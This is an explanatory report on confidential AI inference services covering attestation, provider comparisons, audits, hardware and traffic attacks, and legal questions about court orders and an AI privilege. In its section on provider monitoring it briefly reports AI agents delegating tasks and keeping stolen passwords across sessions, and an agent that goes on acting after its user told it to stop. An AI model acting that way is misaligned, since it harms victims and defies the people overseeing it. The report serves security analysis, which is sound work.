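A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) uses the definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Under that definition, outsiders cannot read or change the data inside, or change the program that processes it. Outsiders include the server's operating system, its administrators and the company that owns it.

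Most current systems protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. Normally, whoever controls the real computer can read everything in the simulated one. Recent server processors from AMD and Intel encrypt the virtual machine's memory with keys that stay inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. NVIDIA's H100 and some newer GPUs have a confidential mode, in which the GPU exchanges encrypted data with the protected virtual machine and locks its debugging interfaces. Meta acknowledges that the H100 does not encrypt the GPU's own memory or the link between GPUs sharing a model. Meta thinks both would be hard to tap, partly because the data moves so fast, and says that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the link.

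### What happens to one prompt

Suppose the defence lawyer sends his client's six pages to a service of this kind. The details vary between systems, but the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. When the protected machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software at all.
2. The machine generates two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt something for the machine, but only the private key, which never leaves the protected memory, can decrypt it.
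3. The lawyer's laptop sends the machine a random number and asks for a report. The processor produces one that contains the fingerprint, the random number and a code derived from the public key, and signs it with a secret key that is unique to that chip.
4. The laptop checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the fingerprint matches approved software, and that the random number and public key are the right ones.
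5. If every check succeeds, the laptop encrypts the six pages so that only this machine can read them, and sends them. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
6. The machine decrypts the pages, runs the model and encrypts the answer. It then wipes the pages and everything it computed from them.

Steps 3 and 4 are remote attestation, in which a signed hardware report lets a distant user check which software a server is running. The laptop does this in the background, so the lawyer doesn't have to look at any codes.

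The signed report has to include the public key. Otherwise an attacker between the laptop and the server could pass on a genuine report with his own key, and the laptop would encrypt the six pages for him. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by Trail of Bits, which audited the system before launch, reports that WhatsApp originally left this number out. Someone who broke into one protected machine once could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere in the world, and received messages from every user who connected to it. Meta fixed this before launch.

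The wiping matters because a model stores intermediate results while it reads a prompt. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that compares several confidential systems and presents a new one, cites research showing that the text can be reconstructed from these results. WhatsApp's servers don't keep the intermediate results after a request, so the phone has to resend the whole conversation with each new request.

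### The public log and the relay

A matching fingerprint shows the laptop which program the server is running, but that program might copy every prompt to a file. Operators therefore publish the fingerprints of their approved software in a public log that they can add to but shouldn't be able to delete from. Meta uses a log kept by Cloudflare, and WhatsApp refuses to connect to a server whose software is not in it. If Meta wanted to run a version that recorded messages, it would have to publish that version's fingerprint first, and researchers could ask to see the program behind it. The log can't prevent Meta from doing this, but it makes it much harder to do secretly. The log also depends on Cloudflare's honesty, because it lacks the mathematical structure that would let anyone detect a later change.

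Several systems also hide who is asking. The user's device sends the encrypted request through a relay, a server that another company runs. The relay receives the user's internet address but can't decrypt the request, and the AI provider receives the request without the address. WhatsApp also gives each phone an anonymous token, which proves the request comes from a genuine user without showing which one.

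This makes it harder to target one person. An insider at Meta who wanted a particular reporter's messages couldn't easily steer her requests to a machine he had tampered with, because the system that assigns requests to machines doesn't receive the sender's identity. But the relay doesn't remove names from the text, so it protects the reporter's identity only as long as the text stays secret.

### Apple, Google and Meta

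Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It first ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended it in June 2026 to Google's data centres, where it uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip called Titan. The models there are Apple's own, built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. They handle the hardest tasks, such as complex reasoning and using other software on the user's behalf.

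Apple says it will publish all the programs that run on these servers, and it lets security researchers examine live machines through a programme that rewards them for finding flaws. *OpenPcc* raises two objections to the original design. Apple has released only part of the source code (the readable version that programmers write), so outsiders can see which program is running but can't rebuild it to confirm that it matches the code. Apple also made the chips used to verify its own servers, so users still had to trust Apple.

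The version in Google's data centres partly answers the second objection. Apple now requires evidence rooted in hardware from at least two independent companies for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. It also keeps a permanent list of every machine in the system. Not all of these protections were in place at the start, and Apple planned to phase them in over the summer. Lugani and Narjala (2026) write in *Verifiable, private AI* that the software Google and Apple developed together for the underlying servers is open source.

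Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the servers that receive requests use AMD's protected memory. The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and Google describes the TPU platform as comparable to a typical trusted execution environment.

At launch, outsiders could inspect much less of Google's system than of Apple's. Google published fingerprints of its programs but not the programs themselves, so a researcher could tell that the software had changed but not what it did. The phone also relied on Google's own check of the servers. Google's internal systems gave a secret key to each server that passed, and the phone checked that the server had the key. Google said it planned to let experts inspect the hardware evidence later.

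Google paid NCC Group (2025), a security company, for a review that took 100 person-days but did not cover the AMD-based platform. The reviewers found that the timing of requests passing through the relay could be used to identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because many people use the system at once, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025).

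WhatsApp uses Private Processing to summarise unread messages and suggest replies. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that Private Processing also runs Incognito Chat, a private way of talking to Meta's assistant. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs to test. It keeps the models and their standing instructions private, but logs the fingerprints of both.

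Reporters may end up relying on this system without choosing to, since a source they message on WhatsApp can ask for an AI summary of the chat. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting lets users keep a chat's messages out of AI features.

### What a professional can buy

A lawyer can use Apple's, Google's and Meta's systems only through features on a phone or computer or in an app. None of the three sells its system as a service for a firm's own case files.

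OpenAI may soon be able to run its models on text it cannot read. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of "Private Inference" with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a system that keeps prompts and answers encrypted outside isolated hardware that customers can check. OpenAI had not published a price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026).

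Anthropic's main contribution so far is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper written with Pattern Labs on how to design such a service. It covers hiding both customers' text and the model itself, which a company like Anthropic doesn't want thieves or a cloud company's staff to copy. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that protecting the model gives the leading labs their own reason to adopt the technology.

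A system described as "confidential" can therefore protect less than the name implies. In this design, letting customers check the software is optional. Without that check, the system might still hide a lawyer's documents from the cloud company that owns the servers, but the lawyer would have to trust Anthropic not to read them. In October 2026 Anthropic was taking over the technology and staff of Opaque, a confidential computing company, according to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026). Anthropic already offers to keep stored prompts under the customer's own keys, which protects the log but doesn't hide the text while the model works on it.

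The Canadian company Cohere sells a confidential service. In September 2026 it added protected hardware to Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate copy of the service. Intel checks the hardware reports, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, and Cohere plans to publish the software that runs the models so that auditors can look for anything that records or leaks text.

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice also sell confidential access to models. NEAR AI, for example, offers GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model. Phala and NEAR AI publish much of their code, so volunteers can examine it.

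A firm with technical staff can also rent the hardware and run an open-weight model on it. In June 2026 Google Cloud began a preview of confidential machines with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and released free software that encrypts prompts between the user and the confidential machine. Confidential machines with the older H100 were already generally available for some uses. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B would fit on an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The firm could run a better model than a laptop can, without letting Google read its files, but it would be responsible for any mistakes in the setup.

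| System | Models | What outsiders can inspect | Available to a firm in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's, some built with Gemini technology | The server programs and live test machines | Only through Apple devices |
| Google Private AI Compute | Gemini | Fingerprints of the programs and a summary of an audit, as of November 2025 | Only through phone features |
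| WhatsApp Private Processing | Meta doesn't release them | The programs, for eligible researchers | Only through WhatsApp |
| Anthropic's design | None yet | A paper | No |
| OpenAI Private Inference | OpenAI's frontier models | OpenAI promises independent checks | Test customers only |
| Cohere Model Vault | Cohere's | Hardware reports; the code is promised | Yes |
| Phala, NEAR AI, Venice | Mostly open-weight | Hardware reports and much of the code | Yes |
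| *OpenPcc* prototype | Llama 3 8B | All of the code | No service, but a firm can run the code |

*OpenPcc* is a research prototype that anyone can rebuild from its source code and run on commercially available hardware. Its model is small and dates from 2024, so few lawyers would want to use it as it stands. Despite the similar name, it appears to be separate from OpenPCC, a free framework on GitHub that InfoQ (2025) pointed developers to.

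### How much slower is it?

The protection slows the model only slightly, at least when the model is small. *OpenPcc* measured this by running Llama 3 8B on the same server with the protections on and off, using prompts of 32 to 1,024 tokens and up to 64 requests at once.

With the protections on, the first word of the answer arrived 6.73 per cent later in the median case, and the rest of the answer came 3.78 per cent more slowly. The longest delay to the first word, 28.9 per cent, was for a single very short prompt, because the security checks take up a larger share of the time. For the largest batch of long prompts, the first word took about 2.7 seconds with or without the protections. Checking the hardware report takes about two seconds, but the laptop can reuse the result for several minutes.

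These figures may not hold for the models professionals want most. The test used one GPU, but a frontier model needs many, and data would have to stay protected as it moves between them. The longest prompt tested was also about a quarter as long as the lawyer's six pages.

### Computing on text that stays encrypted

In theory, a provider can use homomorphic encryption to compute on the text without decrypting it, which removes the need to trust the hardware.

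A number can be encrypted by cubing it, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. The number 2 becomes 8, and 3 becomes 27. Someone who knows only these encrypted numbers can multiply them to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 33. The owner decrypts 18 by raising it to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 6. The other person has multiplied 2 by 3 without seeing either number.

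This scheme is far too weak to protect anything, and it can multiply but not add. Practical schemes do both, but each operation on encrypted data takes far more work than the same operation on ordinary numbers, and a language model needs billions of operations for every word. *OpenPcc* reports that THOR, which runs a language model on encrypted data using GPUs, produces about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 500-token summary would take about 42 minutes. *OpenPcc*'s own prototype produces 88 tokens a second for a single user and would take about six seconds. The two systems differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough.

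Another approach splits the user's text between several computers so that none of them can read it alone. The user has to trust that the computers' owners won't combine their pieces. SPRINT, a system of this kind, also adds random noise, and developers must retrain a model before they can use it with SPRINT.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic concluded in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for AI services. LeMagIT raised the possibility of Anthropic using it with Opaque's technology, but no provider offers a large model this way. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer could replace part of attestation, but they are similarly slow. They slow a model down by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

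### Flaws in the protected software

Attestation shows that a server is running the approved program, but that program can have flaws. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system, eight of them serious. In one, the server loaded a settings file after the processor had taken the software's fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have used the file to load code that copied every message, and the attestation report would still have looked correct.

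The fingerprint also left out the tables that tell an operating system which hardware is attached to the computer, so whoever controlled the server could have invented a device with permission to read the protected memory. Separately, WhatsApp trusted the version number that AMD's chip software gave for itself, so an attacker running an old, insecure version could have lied about it. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why.

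Smaller providers have had break-ins. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an experiment by the security researcher HD Moore, who put fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. Some people did. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala. Phala sells only confidential services, but the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker had also got into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected hardware.

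Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker broke into NEAR AI's system even though the hardware worked as intended. The attacker exploited SGLang, the open-source program NEAR AI used to run its models. One of SGLang's functions can turn incoming data into running code, so it is meant to require a password, but NEAR AI had not set one. A bug in another part of the system let the attacker reach that function from outside. The hardware report would not have revealed the problem to users, because the vulnerable program was the approved one. In August, teemoon, a company that reviews NEAR AI's software, had noted the missing password.

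Venice's weakness was in how it encrypted answers. The user's device sends the protected machine a key for encrypting its reply, but this key travelled outside the encrypted part of the request. Someone at Venice, or an attacker on its servers, could have replaced it with their own key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews of the code, including one by Miller, had missed this. He knows of only one professional audit of the software these companies build on, from 2025, so a firm that buys from them is relying largely on volunteer reviews.

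### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected memory of Intel and AMD processors. In each, someone with access to the server puts a small device between the processor and its memory. The parts cost about $50 to $1,000.

These processors encrypt the same data at the same place in memory the same way every time, so someone who watches the encrypted data can notice when a value repeats. WireTap and TEE.fail used such patterns to recover the secret keys that processors use for attestation. With one of these keys, an attacker can sign a report that makes an unprotected computer look like a protected one.

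Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. This is consistent with their technical documents but fits poorly with the definition Meta quotes, in which a trusted execution environment keeps out people with physical access to the hardware.

An attacker could buy a processor, take it apart at home and use its key to impersonate a server. Meta therefore publishes a list of the processors that WhatsApp should trust, and Apple keeps its list of machines for a similar reason. These lists make a key from any other processor useless, so the attacker has to get at a machine in the right data centre. That rules out most criminals but not the companies that own the buildings, though their staff would have to tamper with servers by hand.

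The chip makers could also break the system, since the checks depend on their signing keys. InfoQ quotes a commenter who said a manufacturer could share access to those keys, either willingly or because it was forced to. If an attacker obtained AMD's main signing key, WhatsApp would accept fake processors as genuine unless another check, such as the published list, caught them. A check by a second company helps only if that company is independent of the chip maker. Cohere's service relies on Intel to verify its hardware reports, so when it runs on Intel processors, Intel both makes the chip and vouches for it. Apple's requirement of evidence from two separate vendors is stronger.

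### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Someone watching the network can learn something about a conversation without decrypting it. Assistants usually send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, an attack that uses these patterns to guess whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. They trained software to pick out conversations about money laundering from ordinary ones, and it worked very well on many companies' models.

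Protected hardware doesn't stop an attacker from inferring a conversation's topic from its network traffic, because the attacker only needs to see the traffic on its way to the user. A café's wifi operator could do this, as could an employer or an internet company working with the police. The attack doesn't recover the text, so a lawyer's client is fairly safe from it. A government employee who uses the office network to ask an assistant how to report wrongdoing is at greater risk, because the topic alone could identify her.

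OpenAI, Microsoft and some other providers responded by adding random filler to their answers, which makes the sizes less informative. Sending the whole answer at once would reveal even less, but users would have to wait for it. Meta also hides the size of some traffic between its own servers so its staff can't infer how WhatsApp's software has classified a message.

All these systems also depend on the mathematics behind their encryption and signatures. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the methods that confidential services use, such as the very common elliptic-curve keys in *OpenPcc* and WhatsApp's servers. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to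 the public and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

The risk is greatest for information that must stay secret for a long time. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted prompt today and decrypt it once someone finds a practical way to do so, even if the server has wiped its memory. A firm that buys a confidential service should therefore ask when the vendor will move to the newer standards.

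## Which of a provider's promises can a customer check?

A customer can check few of an AI provider's promises directly. Nobody outside the company can watch it delete a chat or see which text it trains on, so a broken promise is usually discovered through a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator, sometimes years later. Encryption keys that the customer holds and attested hardware provide better evidence, because the customer's own systems do part of the checking. But a government can press a provider to remove such protections, as Britain did with Apple's encrypted backups.

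### Five kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| What backs the promise | Who could detect a breach, and how soon | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A privacy policy | A regulator, journalist or whistleblower, often after years | A complaint to a regulator, perhaps a lawsuit |
| A negotiated contract | The same people, or the customer if the contract allows inspections | The customer can leave and sue, often for a capped sum |
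| An outside audit | The auditor, usually once a year, if the audit covers that promise | The customer can demand a fix or leave |
| Keys the customer holds | The customer, within hours if someone reads the key log | The customer withdraws the key |
| Attested software with published code | The customer's device, before it sends anything | The device refuses to connect |

A provider can rewrite its privacy policy, and many users never notice. If it breaks the policy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat that as deception. Everalbum, an American photo storage company, had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts. The FTC alleged that the company kept them indefinitely. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had built from users' photos, but included no fine.

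A negotiated contract is harder to change, but it may not cover the provider's next product, as Anthropic's customers with zero data retention found in June 2026. A customer can also sue to recover money lost through a breach, such as a law firm's cost of notifying its clients, but damages cannot make a newspaper's source anonymous again.

The audit report that software companies most often show American customers is the SOC 2. An independent accounting firm examines the company's controls, the procedures it uses to protect data, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add confidentiality, privacy, availability and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were well designed on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period,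 usually three to twelve months.

The auditor tests controls that the provider wrote itself. For a control such as "a program deletes API logs after 30 days", the auditor might read the program's settings and check that it ran on a sample of days. The auditor would not normally search the backups for prompts that the program missed, or look through training data for customers' text. A provider can keep flagged chats for two years and still get a clean report if that is its policy. The report may also leave out suppliers such as the cloud company. A firm should therefore ask for the full Type 2 report and read which products it covers and which failures the auditor found.

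With customer-held keys, the provider's software has to use a key in the customer's account to decrypt stored text, and the customer gets a log of each use. The log would show when the software opened a file, but not what it then did with the contents. The keys protect only the stored copy, not the text the model is working on. Their great advantage is that the customer can cut off access without going to court. Once a law firm withdraws its key, the provider can no longer decrypt the stored text, though it keeps any decrypted copies it made earlier.

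Attested hardware lets the customer's device confirm which program a server is running before it sends the text, but the customer still needs to know what that program does. *OpenPcc* treats a promise to store nothing as a policy claim unless outsiders can rebuild the running program from published code. It compared six earlier systems and found none that an outsider could rebuild, attest and run as a complete service. TikTok has an unusually strong reason to offer proof, since many people would not accept its word, and it has published the code of a system meant to pass this kind of test. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) describes a chatbot built on that system in which users control the encryption key.

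### Testing four common promises

"We do not train on your data" is the hardest of the usual promises to check. A firm could put an invented sentence into its prompts and later ask the provider's newer models to complete it. A correct completion would be strong evidence of a breach. But a model rarely memorises a sentence it has seen once, so a failure to complete it is almost no evidence that the provider kept its promise. The firm would also have to wait months for the next model. Providers may also use text to improve their safety software without counting it as training, so a contract should name both training and safety improvement.

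"We delete after 30 days" can describe either a minimum or a maximum. On one help page, Anthropic described the 30 days for its newest models as a minimum, after which it deletes the text automatically unless it is investigating a safety problem or has a legal duty to keep it. A lawyer who tells a client that the text will be gone in 30 days needs a promise that sets a maximum. An auditor can test whether the deletion program runs, but a court can order the provider to stop deleting, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

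A customer can partly check a provider's promise to store nothing. Some APIs let a developer request an earlier answer by its reference number. If the answer comes back, the provider stored it, but an error shows only that customers cannot retrieve it. The promise also depends on which features the customer uses. Anthropic says that even under zero data retention (ZDR), "structured outputs", which forces an answer into a fixed format, stores some data for up to 24 hours. A vendor's "ZDR" label could also refer to what Anthropic now calls "EFS ZDR", under which the customer keeps a log.

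"We cannot read it" is the strongest promise, and companies have misused it. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption since at least 2016 while holding keys that could unlock customers' meetings. Outside researchers and journalists exposed this about four years after Zoom began making the claim. An AI customer should ask whether the promise covers the provider's software as well as its staff. OpenAI is developing an option to store text under keys its staff do not have, but its automated systems would still read the text to look for misuse.

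### What a provider can promise about court orders

No provider can promise to refuse a valid order for data it holds. In 2013 the FBI demanded the encryption keys of Lavabit, a small email service that Edward Snowden had used. Its owner, Ladar Levison, first handed them over printed in tiny type on eleven pages. A judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them in a usable form. He then closed the company.

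A provider can promise to store less customer data. When a grand jury subpoenaed the encrypted messaging service Signal in 2016, Signal could produce only the dates an account was created and last connected. A provider can also promise to notify users of demands for their data when the law allows, to contest broad demands, and to publish counts of the demands it receives. OpenAI and Anthropic already notify users and publish counts. Customers can't easily check a promise to contest demands, because most disputes with investigators happen in private. A contract can at least require notice, and a firm that never received it could sue.

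### Warrant canaries

Some companies publish a warrant canary, a statement that they have never received a secret order, and remove it if one arrives. In the US, this relies on the view that a court may order a company to keep quiet but has much less power to make it publish a lie. No American court is known to have settled whether removing a canary breaks a gag order.

In its first transparency report, Reddit said it had never received a secret national security demand. The next report, in 2016, omitted the statement, and the company's chief executive said he had been advised not to comment. Readers could guess that a demand had arrived, but not whom it concerned or whether Reddit had complied. Once a company removes such a statement, known as a warrant canary, it can't use it to signal later demands.

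A warrant canary is a published statement that a provider has received no secret orders, which it removes if it receives one. For a large AI provider, a canary is nearly useless. OpenAI receives hundreds of ordinary demands every six months, so its canary could only cover secret national security orders, and US law generally limits companies that have received those to reporting wide ranges. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish its exact numbers and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023. A separate canary for each account would tell a reporter much more, but a judge would probably treat its removal as disclosing the order to her.

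Other countries leave less room for warrant canaries. Australia's 2015 data retention law makes it a crime to reveal that there is, or is not, a warrant for a journalist's phone and internet records. Companies that receive a British order to change their systems are forbidden to reveal it, even to the US Congress, according to FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025). A canary is most useful from a small provider that expects no orders, and a reporter who relies on a canary has to check it regularly.

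### Can a government force a provider to redesign its system?

In the United States, nobody knows for certain. After a shooting in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people in December 2015, the FBI wanted to open an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software to disable this feature. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

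Apple replied that Congress had never given courts this power, that the order would compel it to write code against its beliefs, and that other governments would demand the same software. The government answered that the order concerned one phone, which a dead man had used and which belonged to the county he worked for, and that the county had consented to the search. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn that month, another magistrate judge refused to use the All Writs Act to make Apple unlock a phone. The FBI then found an outside company that could open the San Bernardino phone and dropped its request, so no appeals court decided the question.

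An order to keep one suspect's future chats would be much easier to justify than the order Apple fought, because a provider that already has a logging system would need little new software. An order to make a confidential service copy its users' prompts would require the provider to write, approve and publish a weakened program, which researchers might notice in the public log. The provider could use Apple's arguments against such an order.

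In Britain, the Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice, with a judge's approval, requiring a company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants. In January 2025 Apple received a notice aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to iCloud data on users' own devices. FIPR, a British think tank on information policy, says the notice covered Apple's users worldwide. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that February. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing it, whereas FIPR describes the withdrawal as a refusal. Either way, Apple can now read more of its British customers' data, including the chat history of a local model if a reporter's laptop copies it to iCloud.

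The US government announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. A new order followed, reportedly limited to British users. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, considered it no better. In August 2026 Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal told two campaign groups that Apple had filed a second complaint, Liberty (2026) announced. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed for the first time that Apple had received a notice. In the first half of 2027 it will consider whether the notice was lawful.

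A government spokesperson told Martin that judges can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world should be no different. Apple's supporters reply that thieves and hostile governments could also look for any way in made for the police. The comparison with a home is also limited because this notice restricts the security a company may sell, while a judge's authorisation only lets the police break in.

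The law covers telecommunications operators, a broad term that probably includes companies offering AI assistants. No notice to an AI provider is publicly known, but the secrecy rules mean one could exist. The Apple case suggests that a customer may learn only that a protection has disappeared.

### Should providers inspect what professionals type?

Providers argue that checking each request separately misses serious attacks. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions. The customer may be a victim too, because criminals use stolen company accounts. OpenAI adds that an agent may keep acting after its user has told it to stop, which also becomes clear only over several steps.

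Critics object that a professional who promised secrecy cannot let a stranger's software read everything. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) reports complaints from businesses that Anthropic's storage rule made it difficult to use its most capable models with sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, found more companies considering open models for this reason. A government could also demand that software built to look for weapons plans look for something else. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it planned to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse as users uploaded them to iCloud. It abandoned the plan the following year.

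Automated checking alone is not enough, because serious attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million business conversations a day, ten of which are real attacks. Its software catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. That makes about 1,000 false alarms, so over 99 per cent of the flagged conversations are innocent. Somebody has to read them, or the provider will cut off innocent customers.

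The newest designs have the customer review suspicious activity. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public testing in November 2026. When it finds a suspicious pattern in the customer's log, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers for the customer's security team. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations, and that nobody uses them to train models or safety software. If a firm uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the text stays in that company's systems.

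OpenAI can act against an account based on the limited alerts it receives from Private Safety Processing. A customer who thinks OpenAI is wrong can appeal by sending it the relevant text. To do that, a defence lawyer would have to reveal his client's words to the company, unless he could explain the alert without quoting them.

These designs let fewer people read a secret, but software that the provider controls still reads it. Sending alerts to the customer works well against stolen passwords and badly behaved agents, but poorly if the customer is the attacker. Investigators may also want the alerts, and because OpenAI's alerts contain no part of the conversation, a court might let the police have them without a warrant. Customers also can't see exactly what the software looks for. Publishing its rules would let them check, but would help attackers avoid detection. One compromise would be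 to run the software on attested hardware and show the rules to a few trusted auditors.

The effect on privilege is less clear. An opponent could argue that text is not confidential if a provider's software inspects it. The comparison with email helps the professional here too, because email companies also scan messages for spam and viruses.

### Should the law create an "AI privilege"?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that the law should protect chats with AI as it protects conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He raised the idea in an interview with *The Atlantic*, according to Business Insider, and again in June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve its users' chats. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was asking policymakers for this protection. He wanted exceptions under which software would monitor chats for serious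 misuse and people might review threats to life or a possible large cyberattack. Lawyers may also reveal some confidences to prevent a death, but they don't use software to search every conversation.

Arizona legislators have considered *House Bill 2410* (Arizona House of Representatives, 2026), which would create such a privilege for a chat with an AI if the person would have had one when seeking the same advice from a human professional. Sievers's *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace* (2026) reports that the bill's main sponsor, the lawyer Alexander Kolodin, argued that people get good legal or medical advice only if they can admit what they did wrong. He wanted the courts to work out the details. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists four Republicans, including Kolodin, and one Democrat as sponsors. The House passed the bill 53 to 4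 in February, and it was before a Senate committee by early March, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026).

The bill would help someone like Bradley Heppner, who was asking Claude about his legal defence, in an Arizona state court but not in a federal criminal case, where federal privilege law applies. It would also do little for a reporter who asks an assistant to summarise a leaked memo, because she is not seeking the kind of advice that a lawyer, doctor or priest gives.

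In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins argues that a privilege protects a relationship with someone who owes a duty of secrecy and can lose a licence for breaking it. Nobody proposes a privilege for calculators, though they do some of an accountant's work. He also warns that people could pass ordinary business records through a chatbot to hide them from a court, and that judges could not sort billions of mixed conversations by purpose. He thinks AI companies would benefit most, since they could promise secrecy without building safeguards. The *New York Times* case supports that worry, because a privilege covering users' chats could have denied the newspapers much of their evidence.

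Robbins instead wants laws that limit how long providers keep sensitive chats and what they do with them, require independent audits, and penalise companies that wrongly call their products "privileged" or "confidential". This would turn some promises into legal duties, but a court could still order the provider to hand over whatever it held. Robbins accepts that some people turn to AI because they can't afford a therapist, and answers that they need better access to care. Until they have it, what they tell a chatbot will remain less protected than what others tell a therapist.

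A New Jersey bill takes a similar approach to Robbins's. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that the bill would restrict the use of chat logs for training, advertising and profiling, and generally bar companies from keeping them for more than two years. It would also make companies liable for harm from their chatbots even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in November 2026. Many business customers already have a 30-day limit, but the bill could shorten the five years for which Anthropic may keep consumers' chats for training, depending on how the law treats de-identified copies.
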